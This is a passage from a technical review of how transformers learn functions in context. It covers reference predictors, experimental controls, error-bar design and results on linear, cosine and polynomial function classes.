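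A model that fits linear functions well could therefore score 0.82 after 40 examples, about twice its eventual plateau. Judged against the plateau alone, it would seem to be failing even at recognition. The fair comparison is an in-class fit to the same examples, which Wang and colleagues used. For each prompt, they trained a linear, quadratic or neural-network model on the examples by gradient descent and plotted its error beside the transformer's.

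The peak also helps distinguish plain least squares from a well-tuned ridge regression, because the right penalty on large coefficients removes it. Training a transformer on noiseless linear functions does not reward such a penalty, so one would expect the transformer's errors to peak too. Wang and colleagues did observe peaks in transformers tested outside their pre-training function class.

Test functions can break the formula's assumptions. For the cubic functions in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the part that a linear fit misses is largest where the inputs are largest, and those examples influence the coefficients most. With 20 inputs and many examples, this makes the excess over the floor about 30% larger than the formula gives. Running least squares on the actual prompts needs no correction.

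### The expected error of copying

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* derives the nearest-neighbour error mathematically instead of running the method. Its functions come from a Gaussian process with variance σ_f² and kernel k, and the outputs contain noise with variance σ_ε². If the nearest example is a distance r from the query, the copying error is the difference between two noisy outputs, with variance:

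V(r) = 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε² − 2k(r)

This variance is smaller when the kernel links the two inputs more strongly. The error is Gaussian, so its mean absolute value is √(2/π) × √V(r).

The remaining step is to average over the distance. With n inputs, counting the query, spread evenly over a range of length L, the chance that none of the others is within r of the query is (1 − 2r/L)^(n−1), ignoring the ends of the range. Differentiating gives the probability density of the distance, and so:

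expected absolute error = √(2/π) × ∫ √V(r) × (2(n − 1)/L) × (1 − 2r/L)^(n−2) dr

The integral runs from 0 to L/2. The paper's final formula has V(r), but its derivation gives the square root of V(r). The square root must be right, because the noise alone causes an average error of 0.025. Both variances are 0.001 in this study, so without the root the expected error could never exceed about 0.003.

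With the square root included, copying has an expected absolute error of about 0.05 when there is one example to copy from. With 49 examples, this falls to about 0.036 for the smoothest functions and 0.039 for the roughest. The study presents this curve as an upper bound for a model that repeats the output of the closest input. The outputs have a total variance of 0.002, so always answering zero, the average over all functions, gives an expected absolute error of 0.036. Copying can never do better than that here, because it adds the noise in the copied output to the noise in the query's output. A model could therefore beat the nearest-neighbour curve while ignoring the inputs, so the constant predictor needs to be on the same graph.

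The study's strongest reference predictor is Gaussian-process regression with the kernel that generated the functions, so this general method is also the informed fit. If its settings are exactly right, no method can beat it on average. The language models sometimes beat it on quickly varying functions after a few examples, which suggests either chance or imperfect settings.

### Matching predictions point by point

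Two predictors can have the same error and behave very differently. For example, a model that always outputs 0.42 × f(x) reproduces the exact shape of f, including both the slope and the wave, but at too small a scale. Its error is about a third of the variance, the same as that of the best line, which captures only the slope.

Comparing a model's predictions with a reference's can distinguish the two even when their errors are equally large. Akyürek and colleagues define the squared prediction difference as the average of (model's prediction − reference's prediction)², using the same examples and query for both. If the model and the reference have the same mean squared error E, and their errors average zero and have correlation ρ, this difference equals 2E(1 − ρ). It is zero only if their errors are identical, and 2E if their errors are uncorrelated. The squared prediction difference between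 the cautious model and the best line is about 28% of the variance of f, which is large enough to tell them apart.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions. The normalised difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours matched the transformer much less closely. Prompts with fewer examples than input variables were the most informative, because several linear functions then fit the examples exactly and different methods choose different ones.

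The query should also be at a point where the references disagree. The best line and the true f give the same output at x = 0.25, where the cosine is zero, so querying there wouldn't distinguish them. At x = 0, they differ by 0.5.

The other transformers in an experiment can also serve as references. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained two specialist models, one on linear functions with all coefficients nonzero and one on linear functions with only 2 nonzero coefficients, and a third model on both kinds. They measured the distance between the third model's predictions and each specialist's, and divided it by the distance between the two specialists' predictions. A value of 0 means the third model's predictions are identical to that specialist's, and a value of 1 means they differ as much as the two specialists' predictions do. This shows directly which class the model is using, or whether it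 is mixing them.

Comparing fitted coefficients is less reliable outside the linear case. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear function to a model's predictions at many queries and compared its coefficients with those of each reference. For the sum f, however, the closest line to a perfect set of predictions is 0.5x, which is also the best in-class line. The coefficients would be the same whether the model fit the wave or missed it completely.

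*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* instead measures how probable a model's predictions are under Gaussian processes with different kernels. This measure favours rough kernels because they give wider ranges of plausible outputs and so penalise large misses less. When the researchers applied it to predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, those predictions were more probable under a rough kernel than under the smooth one that produced them. They tried to correct for this by estimating an extra variance and adding it for every kernel. After the correction, smoother kernels explained the language models' predictions better in some cases. Squared differences from each kernel's prediction don't have this bias because they don't depend on the width of the range.

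### Sweeping the query

If a researcher keeps the examples in a transformer's prompt fixed and varies the query, the predictions trace out the function the model has fitted to those examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted such curves for models trained on lines, cosines or both.

The reference predictions for f are easy to tell apart. The in-class fit is a straight line or a level wave, while the informed fit is a wave that climbs steadily. Copying the nearest example gives a staircase, with jumps halfway between neighbouring inputs. Gaussian-process regression with a standard kernel follows the examples closely and drifts back towards zero in wide gaps between them. A researcher can also measure the line and wave components of a model's curve by fitting a·x + b·cos(2πx) to it. A model that fits only the line gives a = 0.5 and b = 0, while the cautious model gives 0.21 for both.

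A function with many inputs can't be drawn as a single curve, so Garg and colleagues examined the model's predictions in two other ways. They plotted the predictions as the query moved along a straight line through the origin in a random direction. They also calculated the gradient of the prediction, which is how much it changes with a small change in each of the 20 inputs. For a linear function, the gradient should point in the same direction as the vector of true coefficients. Fewer than 20 examples determine only part of this vector, so in those cases they compared the gradient with that part. The two directions agreed almost perfectly.

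A sweep has to stay within the range of inputs used in training. Garg and colleagues found that doubling the size of the query alone had little effect on the error, but that the error grew beyond that. A curve that departs from the reference at its ends may therefore reflect unfamiliar inputs. Each sweep also shows the fit to only one set of examples, and a model may fit the wave with one set but not with another. Repeating the sweep with new examples from the same function shows how often the fit fails.

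## Controls that rule out other explanations

If a transformer trained on linear functions predicts badly when given examples of a cubic, the cause may be the unfamiliar function, but it may also be a longer prompt or larger numbers than any in training. A good result can have other causes too. Most of the controls repeat the test with one condition changed.

### False failures

A model that does badly on its own pre-training class can't show much about other classes, so a researcher should first run an in-class check. The check has to match the main test in scale. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) describes a transformer trained on straight lines whose inputs, slopes and intercepts ranged from −100 to 100. On lines where all of these were between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was about 2,200, although the mean squared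 output there is only 0.44. That error is tiny relative to the training data, where the mean squared output is about 11 million. The check also has to cover every class in the training mixture. When Naim and colleagues trained models on one polynomial degree after another, the error on earlier degrees could rise again after training had moved on to later ones.

Prompt length is another common cause of failure. The training prompts for Garg and colleagues' 20-input linear model had at most 41 examples. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that such models get worse on linear functions when the prompt is longer than in training. Removing the position encodings, which mark each item's place in the sequence, helped considerably on these longer prompts and made almost no difference at the training lengths. The simplest control is to keep test prompts within the training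 length. However, the plateau that recognition predicts may not be visible until 100 examples or more, in which case the training prompts need to be that long too.

Output size is an easily overlooked explanation for differences in error between function classes. Wang and colleagues used linear, quadratic and cubic functions with the same Gaussian inputs and coefficients, so the mean squared output works out to 20 for the linear functions, 60 for the quadratics and 300 for the cubics. A mean squared error of 20 is therefore no better than always predicting zero on the linear functions, but it is only 7% of the mean squared output on the cubics. Dividing the quadratics by √3 and the cubics by √15 gives all three classes the same mean squared output. The cubics will still produce occasional extreme outputs, so it is worth checking whether the errors are concentrated there.

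A change in scale alone can make a model fail. Naim and colleagues trained a model on lines with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1, then widened that range in the test. The error was 2% of the mean squared output at twice the range and 65% at ten times the range, while least squares remained exact. A standard transformer's final normalising step limits the size of its output, which explains part of the failure, but a model retrained without that step failed in much the same way. The researchers also tried dividing the outputs in each prompt by their scale, then multiplying the prediction by the same factor. This helped with the largest functions but raised the error at the original scale from 0.000009 to 0.1. Choosing test functions similar in size to the training functions avoids this added error.

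Finally, a model may fail because the task is too hard for any model of its design. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) gives an example with parity, where the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers that didn't write out reasoning steps struggled with new inputs even when the hidden subsets were the same as in training. If such a model failed on parity after training on something else, the difficulty of parity alone could explain the failure.

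The control for difficulty is to train a second model of the same design on the test class. Wang and colleagues did something similar. Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, had scored near the 10% expected from guessing on an artificial task of sorting words into ten classes, but a small transformer trained on the same kind of task could do it. However, the small model's words were lists of 20 numbers, while Llama's were lists of 4,096, only 30 of which affected the answer. This control therefore only partly rules out difficulty as the explanation for Llama's score.

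A second model can also fail because of how it was trained. Garg and colleagues' transformers made almost no progress on linear functions of 50 inputs in 500,000 steps, but came close to the lowest possible error when training started with simpler functions and shorter prompts.

### False successes

Every score should be reported with R, since a low error means little when R is close to 0. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on separate waves, but not on sums, could predict sums of sin x and cos x. After 30 to 40 examples, its squared error was 0.0017, slightly lower than the 0.0027 of a model trained on another sum. They suggest that the two waves are too similar for the sum to be much of a test. Calculating R for this pair on the inputs they used would show whether they are right.

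A model can also get a low error by copying the output of an example close to the query. If 40 inputs are scattered evenly between −1 and 1, the nearest one is typically about 0.025 from the query, so copying its output works well for any smooth function. The problem is worse when the query exactly repeats an example. With 10 examples of a 20-input linear function, no method can get below an average error of 0.5 on new queries, but Garg and colleagues' model had an error of 0.001 when the query repeated an example.

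To rule out smoothing between nearby examples, a researcher can keep all examples out of a band of inputs, such as 0.2 to 0.6, and place the queries inside it. The band should be wide enough for the function to bend within it, or smoothing between the edges could still predict the values there. The training inputs should have covered the band. Because the model may not have been trained on examples with such a gap, the researcher should also test the same gap with an in-class function.

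The outputs in the prompt also reveal the range of plausible answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their models with random guesses within the function's range. On combinations of waves, guessing had an average squared error of 0.156, and the model that had trained on no sums had about a third of that, 0.049. Part of this gap arises because a random guess adds its own spread to the spread of the outputs. If the two spreads are equal, always predicting the average would reduce the error to 0.078.

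Shuffling the outputs among the examples tests for this, because it preserves their range and average but breaks their connection to the inputs. A model that relies only on the range will score about the same, while one that fits a function should do much worse. For least squares with 20 inputs and 40 shuffled examples, the expected error is about twice the outputs' variance. The control is uninformative when R is close to 1, because the best in-class fit is then little better than a constant. De Wynter used a similar control, replacing the instructions in language-model prompts with random words. With enough examples, accuracy came close to or matched the original, so the instructions' meaning can't have contributed much.

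A familiar function can look new if its outputs are unfamiliar. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a linear function of the input, rounded down, determined the correct label. Models trained on a wide range of labels could handle labels they had never seen. That training no longer helped when the function was quadratic, even if the correct label appeared in the prompt. The models had been computing a familiar linear score and copying the label of an example with the same score.

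The target may also have been in the training data. For a model trained from scratch, a researcher can draw new functions after training and measure how far each one is from the nearest training function, as Garg and colleagues did with their coefficient lists. If the prompt or the scoring was adjusted on one set of functions, the final test should use a new set to prevent accidental tuning.

### Separating a shift in inputs from a shift in the function

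Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, made an early attempt to isolate the effect of the inputs. They defined "covariate shift over prompts" as a change in which prompts occur, but not in the right answer to any given prompt. They trained transformers on linear functions of 10 inputs, each averaging 0, then tested them on linear functions whose inputs averaged 2 or 4. The transformers got somewhat worse at 2 and no longer learned from the examples at 4. Because the functions were linear in both training and testing, a change in function class can't explain the decline.

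Adding noise to the outputs doesn't meet their definition, because it changes the best prediction for the same prompt from the least squares prediction to the ridge regression prediction.

Their experiment still made the outputs larger as well as the inputs unfamiliar, because moving the average of all 10 inputs from 0 to 4 raises the mean squared output from 10 to 170. Two of Garg and colleagues' results help to separate these changes. Tripling the inputs has the same effect on the outputs as tripling the coefficients, because w·(3x) = (3w)·x. After 40 examples, the error was 0.58 with tripled inputs but only 0.028 with tripled coefficients, so for that model, most of the added error must have come from the inputs themselves rather than the larger outputs. Naim and colleagues also ruled out input size as an explanation. They trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it between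 −1 and 0, where the magnitudes are the same, and its predictions still became much worse.

A complete design tests an in-class and an out-of-class function on both familiar and shifted inputs. Comparing the two functions on familiar inputs shows the effect of the function, provided their outputs are of similar size. Comparing familiar and shifted inputs for the in-class function shows the effect of the input shift. If the model does badly only on the out-of-class function with shifted inputs, the cause could be the combination, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the function alone.

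Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, varied the tasks, the inputs and the prompt length separately. Their transformers worked on linear tasks moderately different from those in training if the training tasks were diverse enough. More varied training data helped with shifted inputs, and removing the position encodings helped with longer prompts. A single test that varied all three at once would not have shown which fix was needed.

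### How many functions, and how many models

A model's scores on queries about the same function are correlated, because if the function is easy for the model, most of its queries will be easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem for exam questions about a shared passage of text. If the scores on one function are perfectly correlated, 50 queries about it count as one observation.

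The standard correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of queries per function and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two queries of the same function. The design effect multiplies the squared standard error calculated as if all queries were independent.

For example, suppose a model's average error is 0.30 of the variance. Errors differ between functions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and between queries on the same function with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then ρ is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, and the standard errors are:

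| Functions | Queries per function | Total queries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.022 |

Running a hundred times as many queries on the same 20 functions barely changes the standard error, but spreading 1,000 queries over 200 functions cuts it by more than half. Treating the 1,000 queries on 20 functions as independent would give a standard error of 0.021, less than a third of the correct figure. If the best in-class error is 0.40, the 95% interval with 20 functions, about 0.15 to 0.45, is still consistent with recognition. With 200 functions and 50 queries each, the interval narrows to about 0.26 to 0.34, which excludes recognition.

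Errors on real functions can vary even more than this. Naim and colleagues report an average error of 27.1 for straight lines at ten times the training range, with a standard deviation of 2.3 across five sets of 100 functions. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 23 between individual functions, almost as large as the average.

A paired comparison needs fewer functions than one that uses separate sets of functions. The researcher runs the in-class fit on the same prompts as the model and analyses the difference in error for each function. If both errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 across functions and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the mean difference with 20 functions is 0.03. With separate sets of 20 functions, it would be 0.095.

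The usual formulas are less reliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard normal-theory intervals below a few hundred data points, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for clustered methods at about 50 clusters. Twenty functions are too few by either standard. A common alternative is to resample the results many times and measure how much the average varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and the equivalent here is to resample whole functions.

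The unit also depends on the claim. Two hundred cubics are 200 observations for a claim about cubics, but only one for a claim about out-of-class functions in general. Testing many kinds of function makes a false positive more likely. At the 5% level, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every comparison made, including any the user might not have reported.

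Testing on more functions can't remove the differences between training runs. Garg and colleagues trained three models in each setting from different random starting points. The models' errors matched closely on ordinary linear functions but varied widely when the inputs were rescaled, even for functions of 10 inputs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that models' success at adding numbers longer than those in training depended heavily on the initial weights and the order of the training data.

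If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single run's estimate of how well the training method performs is uncertain by at least that much, however many functions the test includes. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 0.045. One run is enough for a claim about one particular model. Naim and colleagues' error bars don't include variation between training runs, because their five seeds changed the test data and not the training.

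### From results to a verdict

The table gives a verdict for each pattern of results. Where several rows apply, the highest one takes priority.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The in-class error is high at the length and scale of the test | Cannot tell: the model or the prompt may be at fault |
| The model fails, and so does a second model trained on the test class | Cannot tell: the task may be too hard for this design or training method |
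| R is close to 0 | Cannot tell: recognition and learning both predict a low error |
| The interval includes both the in-class fit's error and a clearly lower one, or training runs disagree | Cannot tell: the test needs more functions or more runs |
| Shuffling the outputs hardly changes the error, and R is well below 1 | The model is using the range of the outputs, not fitting a function |
| The error is low near examples but high in held-out bands, where in-class functions still give good results | Copying or local smoothing |
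| The error matches that of the in-class fit, and so do the individual predictions | Recognition |
| The error is well above that of the in-class fit, although a second model can learn the class | Failure outside the class, without even a good in-class fit |
| After many examples, the error is below the best in-class error, including in held-out bands, for newly drawn functions and in several training runs | Learning in the strict sense, for the kinds of function tested |

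## Results from small models trained on known functions

In 2023, Yadlowsky and colleagues tested how transformers trained on one or two known function classes handle functions outside those classes. They used the same model design as Garg and colleagues, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, but trained longer. Training ran for one million steps with 1,024 sequences per step, covering about a billion functions, compared with 32 million in the earlier study.

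The functions came from four base classes: dense linear functions (with all 20 coefficients nonzero), sparse linear functions, two-layer ReLU networks and cosine waves of a single input.

The researchers drew all inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution and added no noise to the outputs in the main experiments. To train a model on a mixture of two function classes, they drew each sequence from one class with probability w and from the other with probability 1 − w, so each training function came from only one class.

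### Choosing between known classes

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) showed that a single transformer can handle both linear regression and linear classification, using the examples to tell which one it faces. Transformers trained on only one of those tasks fell short of the best possible results on the other. Yadlowsky and colleagues later found the same for dense and sparse linear functions. Specialists trained on one kind predicted the other poorly, but a model trained on equal shares of both could choose the right class from the examples and do about as well as each specialist on that specialist's own class. It did slightly worse at some prompt lengths, though the gap shrank quickly as the prompt grew. The exact shares made little difference as long as neither class was too rare. Mixtures of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave similar results.

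A model with 0.2 million parameters did relatively badly on dense functions. On sparse functions, even a model with 1.2 million parameters did much worse than the full-sized one. Model size made no difference on ReLU networks.

The mixed model did not always choose one class over the other. When the test function had about 4 nonzero coefficients, its predictions after 16 examples fell between those of the two specialists. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have ruled out the sparse class completely, because without noise no function with 2 nonzero coefficients can match 16 examples of a function with 4. The transformer behaved as if the outputs contained some noise. Its predictions still followed the kind of function it was trained on, because the average of two linear functions is linear.

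### Blends and extreme frequencies

The in-between predictions suggested that a transformer might be able to combine classes it had learned separately. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by plotting the predictions of three models, one trained on straight lines, one on cosines and one on both. The model trained on both fit pure lines and pure cosines well, but none of the three could fit a weighted sum of a line and a cosine.

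The predictions were reasonable when either the line or the cosine made up most of the sum, as one would expect from a model that uses the closest function from its training. They became erratic, in ways the examples did not justify, when both contributed substantially. The model trained only on lines was less erratic and predicted roughly the line of best fit.

The evidence for this is plotted curves for a few prompts. The study gives no average error for the sums, so readers can't tell how often the mixed model failed or how far its error exceeded the best in-class error.

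The other test used cosines with frequencies that were very rare in training. The models performed well on moderately rare frequencies but broke down as the frequencies moved outside the range from 0.01 to 5. The paper's figure of about 100 training functions in a billion outside this range comes from an upper limit on their probability. The exact probability gives about 23, nearly all of them above 5. By the same calculation, about 3,000 training functions had a frequency above 4, and about 2% had one above 2.

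Rarity may not be the only reason for the breakdown at high frequencies, since a wave of frequency 5 goes through 20 cycles between −2 and 2, where about 95% of the inputs fall. Very low frequencies would better isolate the effect of rarity, because a wave with a frequency below 0.01 is almost flat over the same range and any reasonable fitting method should predict it well.

### Fitting the wrong kind of function

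To examine more closely what a transformer does with an unfamiliar class of functions, Wang and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of three classes with 20 inputs: linear functions, quadratic functions (a weighted sum of the squared inputs) and two-layer ReLU networks. They tested each transformer on all three classes, with up to 100 examples per prompt, and compared it with linear, quadratic and ReLU network models fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

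Given enough examples from an unfamiliar function class, a transformer's error came close to that of the standard model for the class it was trained on. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions fit quadratics very poorly, about as a linear fit does. For Gaussian inputs centred on zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, so no linear function can beat always predicting zero. Least squares does even worse, with an expected error of about twice the mean squared output after 40 examples and still a quarter above it after 100, according to the formula of Belkin and colleagues.

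The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also showed the least-squares peak at 20 examples when tested on a new class. A peak at exactly 20 suggests a fit with 20 coefficients. Wang and colleagues go further and call such a peak unique to linear regression, but neural networks can produce similar peaks. Models trained on a million linear functions did no better on quadratics or ReLU networks than models trained on a thousand.

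Exact least squares would have been a better reference for the linear and quadratic models, particularly around 20 examples. Wang and colleagues instead trained the reference models with 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a step size of 0.001. If each step used the average squared error over the examples, a linear layer would move about 86% of the way to the least-squares solution in a typical direction, and much less in directions where the inputs barely vary. Those directions cause the peak, so stopping early should flatten it.

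The researchers then trained one transformer on all three classes and tested it on four new ones: square-root, cubic and linear-plus-quadratic functions, and networks with sigmoid units. Its error on each was close to that of the best model trained on a single class. Wang and colleagues conclude that a transformer picks the most suitable class from its training even when the test function belongs to none of them.

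However, the ReLU-trained model was the best single-class model in all four tests, so a mixed model that always fitted a ReLU network, whatever the examples, would have produced the same results. Showing that the mixed model selects a class based on the examples would require testing it on unfamiliar functions for which different single-class models do best. For example, the quadratic-trained model should do best on quadratics with a small extra term that no class contains.

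### How known tasks compete for weight

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about this kind of selection. It covers linear tasks only. The training data come from several clusters of linear functions, and each cluster has a typical list of coefficients and a typical average input. A training sequence is generated in four steps:

1. Pick a cluster at random, according to its share of the training data.
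2. Draw a list of coefficients near the cluster's centre, with variance σ_w², and an average input near its centre, with variance σ_μ².
3. Draw the inputs around that average, with variance σ_x².
4. Calculate the outputs and add noise with variance σ_y².

All of these distributions are Gaussian. Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee had already worked out the best possible predictor for such data. It calculates a prediction for each cluster and takes a weighted average. For two clusters A and B, the weights after T examples satisfy:

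weight of A / weight of B = (share of A / share of B) × exp(input term + error term)

The input term compares the inputs in the prompt with each cluster's typical input, μ_A or μ_B:

input term = [sum of |x_i − μ_B|² − sum of |x_i − μ_A|²] / [2(σ_x² + (T + 1)σ_μ²)]

The sums run over the T examples and the query. If the inputs are closer to A's centre, the term is positive and A gains weight. The numerator and denominator both grow with the number of examples, so the term settles at a finite value. If the average test input is at distance 1 from A's centre and 2 from B's, and σ_μ² = 1, the term approaches (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which favours A by about 4.5 to 1 however long the prompt becomes.

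The error term depends on how well each cluster's typical function fits the examples. It has a simple form when the inputs are spread equally in all directions, with an average square of 1 in each:

error term = (E_B − E_A) / [2(σ_w² + σ_y²/T)]

E_A and E_B are the mean squared errors of the two typical functions on the examples. If A's error is lower by 0.5, with σ_w² = 0.25 and σ_y² = 1, this term favours A by 1.6 to 1 after 4 examples and 2.6 to 1 after 100, and never by more than about 2.7 to 1. The term has a limit because each cluster contains many functions, so a poor fit by the typical one doesn't rule out the others. In a choice between individual functions, the odds keep growing with every example.

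The examples also move each cluster's coefficients towards the least-squares solution. In the same case, the coefficients move half of the distance after 4 examples and 96% after 100. With a long prompt, A and B therefore predict almost the same thing, so their relative weights hardly matter. The prediction converges to the best linear fit, whatever function produced the examples.

Wang and colleagues' new claim is that the error term favours the cluster with the lower error. Their proof relies on conditions they call mild, but one of them, as stated in the preprint, can't hold for functions of two or more inputs. It requires the matrix x_i x_iᵀ, built from a single example's input, to have no eigenvalue below 1. With two or more inputs, this matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero in every direction at right angles to x_i.

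The claim still holds if the inputs are spread equally in all directions, as the simple form of the error term shows, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. A's coefficients differ from the least-squares solution by 1.5 in the low-variance direction, and B's differ by 1 in the high-variance direction. A's excess error is 2.25 and B's is 9, so A fits the examples better. But B's coefficients are closer to the solution, and with enough examples the error term favours B.

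Wang and colleagues checked the theory on functions of three inputs, using four clusters and a ReLU network as the test function. In one set of runs, the clusters differed only in their coefficients, and those with lower error got more weight. In the other set, they differed only in their typical inputs, and the closest cluster got the most weight. But they calculated these weights and predictions from the formula, so the runs confirm the mathematics without testing a trained transformer.

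The theorem applies to any kind of network that reaches the lowest possible training error, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage. This condition is a major limitation for real networks, because a transformer can come very close to the lowest training error and still differ from the formula on prompts that training almost never produced. Out-of-class functions produce such prompts. The theorem also does not cover the choice between linear functions and ReLU networks that the mixed-model experiments involved.

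### Erratic curves and orderly fits

Both studies found that transformers fail outside their pre-training classes, but Yadlowsky and colleagues saw erratic predictions, while Wang and colleagues saw models fit the data with the best function from their pre-training class. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study didn't examine how the models behaved on unfamiliar functions. The findings partly agree, though, because Yadlowsky's model trained only on lines drew roughly the best-fitting line, as Wang's results would predict. The erratic curves came from models also trained on cosines.

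An in-class fit with cosines could also look erratic. Least squares can find the coefficients of linear and quadratic functions directly, and with enough examples there is one best answer. But a cosine's value can change sharply with its frequency. At x = 2, raising the frequency from 1 to 1.25 moves the wave by half a cycle and turns a peak into a trough. Several quite different frequencies may therefore fit the same examples about equally well, and a small change in the examples can switch the best fit from one to another. Comparing the transformer's curve with the Bayesian prediction for lines and cosines on the same prompts would test this explanation, but neither study reports such a comparison.

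The number of input variables may matter too. With 20 input variables and no more than 20 examples, some linear function fits almost any set of outputs exactly, so the prompt could in principle have come from the training data. With one input variable, a single example fixes the slope of a line through the origin, and a second example from a blended function does not fit that line. A few more examples rule out nearly all cosines. After that, Yadlowsky's mixed model was receiving prompts that its training could not have produced, and its training did not favor any particular response.

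The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared average errors, which can match even when the individual predictions don't. Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted individual curves, where any irregularity is visible. The predictions of some of Wang's transformers might look less orderly if plotted along a line through the input space.

Naim and colleagues' tests with enlarged coefficients are evidence that the transformer had not learned a general form of least squares, gradient descent started from zero, or kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that predicts from similarities between inputs. With all three methods, multiplying every output in the prompt by ten also multiplies the prediction by ten. The error of kernel ridge regression with a standard kernel stayed near 0.5% of the mean squared output at every scale they tried. The transformer's error rose from 0.002%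 at the training scale to about 15% at three times that scale.

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) traces part of the problem to limits on the model's output. Beyond a certain point, the predictions stop following the function and stay at fixed values, which depend on the smallest and largest values seen in training. Larger models have a slightly wider output range. Naim and colleagues found the same limits for polynomials up to degree 6. They also found that on unfamiliar data, the model's attention can concentrate on a small part of the prompt, leaving it fewer examples to use. A transformer could therefore fit an unfamiliar function in an orderly way while the function's values are of a familiar size, but go wrong outside that range.

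Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiment with blended functions, and they report averages, which the original did not. They trained their comparison model on five kinds of wave but not on sums of waves. The table gives the model's mean squared error after 31 to 40 examples, averaged over 128 runs, next to the error of random guesses within the function's range.

| Test function | Model's error | Random guesses |
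|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average of four kinds) | 0.00002 | 0.042 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.093 |
| sin 2x + cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.097 |
| cos x + cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.091 |
| sin x + sin 2x | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.095 |
| Sum of all four | 0.184 | 0.359 |

The original finding holds, but the size of the failure varies widely. The model's error on the hardest sum of two familiar waves was about 35 times its error on the easiest. More examples helped much less on sums than on single waves. Between the first ten examples and the last ten, the error fell about 200-fold on single waves, but only from 0.218 to 0.184 on the sum of all four.

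Zhang and colleagues say that on sums, the model typically follows one of the two waves, which supports Wang's account. But following one wave can't explain all of the error. For sin x + cos 2x, always answering the average would probably give an error of about 0.05, and the model did slightly worse. A good fit of either wave alone should have given a smaller error. The model seems to use a familiar kind of function but, for at least some sums, fit it badly.

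### From small models to large ones

The 2023 study's experiment on lines and cosines drew unusual attention. Business Insider presented the study that November as a major blow to hopes for human-level AI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, took it as a reason for caution about how soon such AI would arrive. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton agreed that people had overestimated language models, but pointed out that the paper "isn't even about LLMs". The model was about the size of a small GPT-2 or smaller, and was trained on at most two kinds of function and no text.

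A model trained on the internet has seen many kinds of patterns, including tables of data, worked regressions and programs that calculate functions. It may have learned to fit curves in general because no short list of known functions would have been enough. Training only on lines and cosines doesn't reward that ability, since a model can get a nearly perfect score by recognising the two classes. Its failure on their sum is therefore weak evidence of what richer training would produce.

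Jim Fan of Nvidia replied differently, arguing that machine learning always has to "cover the test distribution in training". In his view, language models work well because their training text covers almost every task people care about. He accepts the result but denies that it matters much in practice. If he is right, a large model could rely entirely on recognizing tasks from its training and still seem able to learn nearly anything.

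Both research teams acknowledge the gap between these small models and language models. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to narrow it by dividing the numbers into ranges and turning each range into a token, since language models work with tokens. Even after long training, the model hardly improved, so they couldn't run the test in that form. They add that it is much less clear what would count as a function class, or a blend of two, in natural language. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to know whether models such as GPT-4 have the same limitation. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a large model's success, because its training text may have contained similar tasks.

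In an experiment that lies between the two settings, Zhang and colleagues took LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on simple functions such as −|x| and x². It still performed poorly on compositions, in which the output of one function becomes the input of another, unless the additional training had included some. Broad pretraining was therefore not enough by itself, but the additional training was narrow and may have pushed the model towards treating every prompt as one of a few familiar functions.

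Small models can also fit functions they weren't trained on under some conditions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, transformers trained on a large enough region of the space of linear functions could fit linear functions outside that region.

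## Which training data let a model go beyond its class

The models that failed on blends of lines and cosines had trained on only a few narrow function classes. Other experiments vary the training data while keeping the model much the same, to find out when the model starts to fit functions missing from that data.

### The number of training functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained each transformer on a fixed list of linear functions. Each function had 8 coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and each prompt held up to 16 examples with noisy outputs. The longest lists had about a million functions. The main models trained on 128 million sequences regardless of list length, so each function on a short list appeared far more often than one on a long list.

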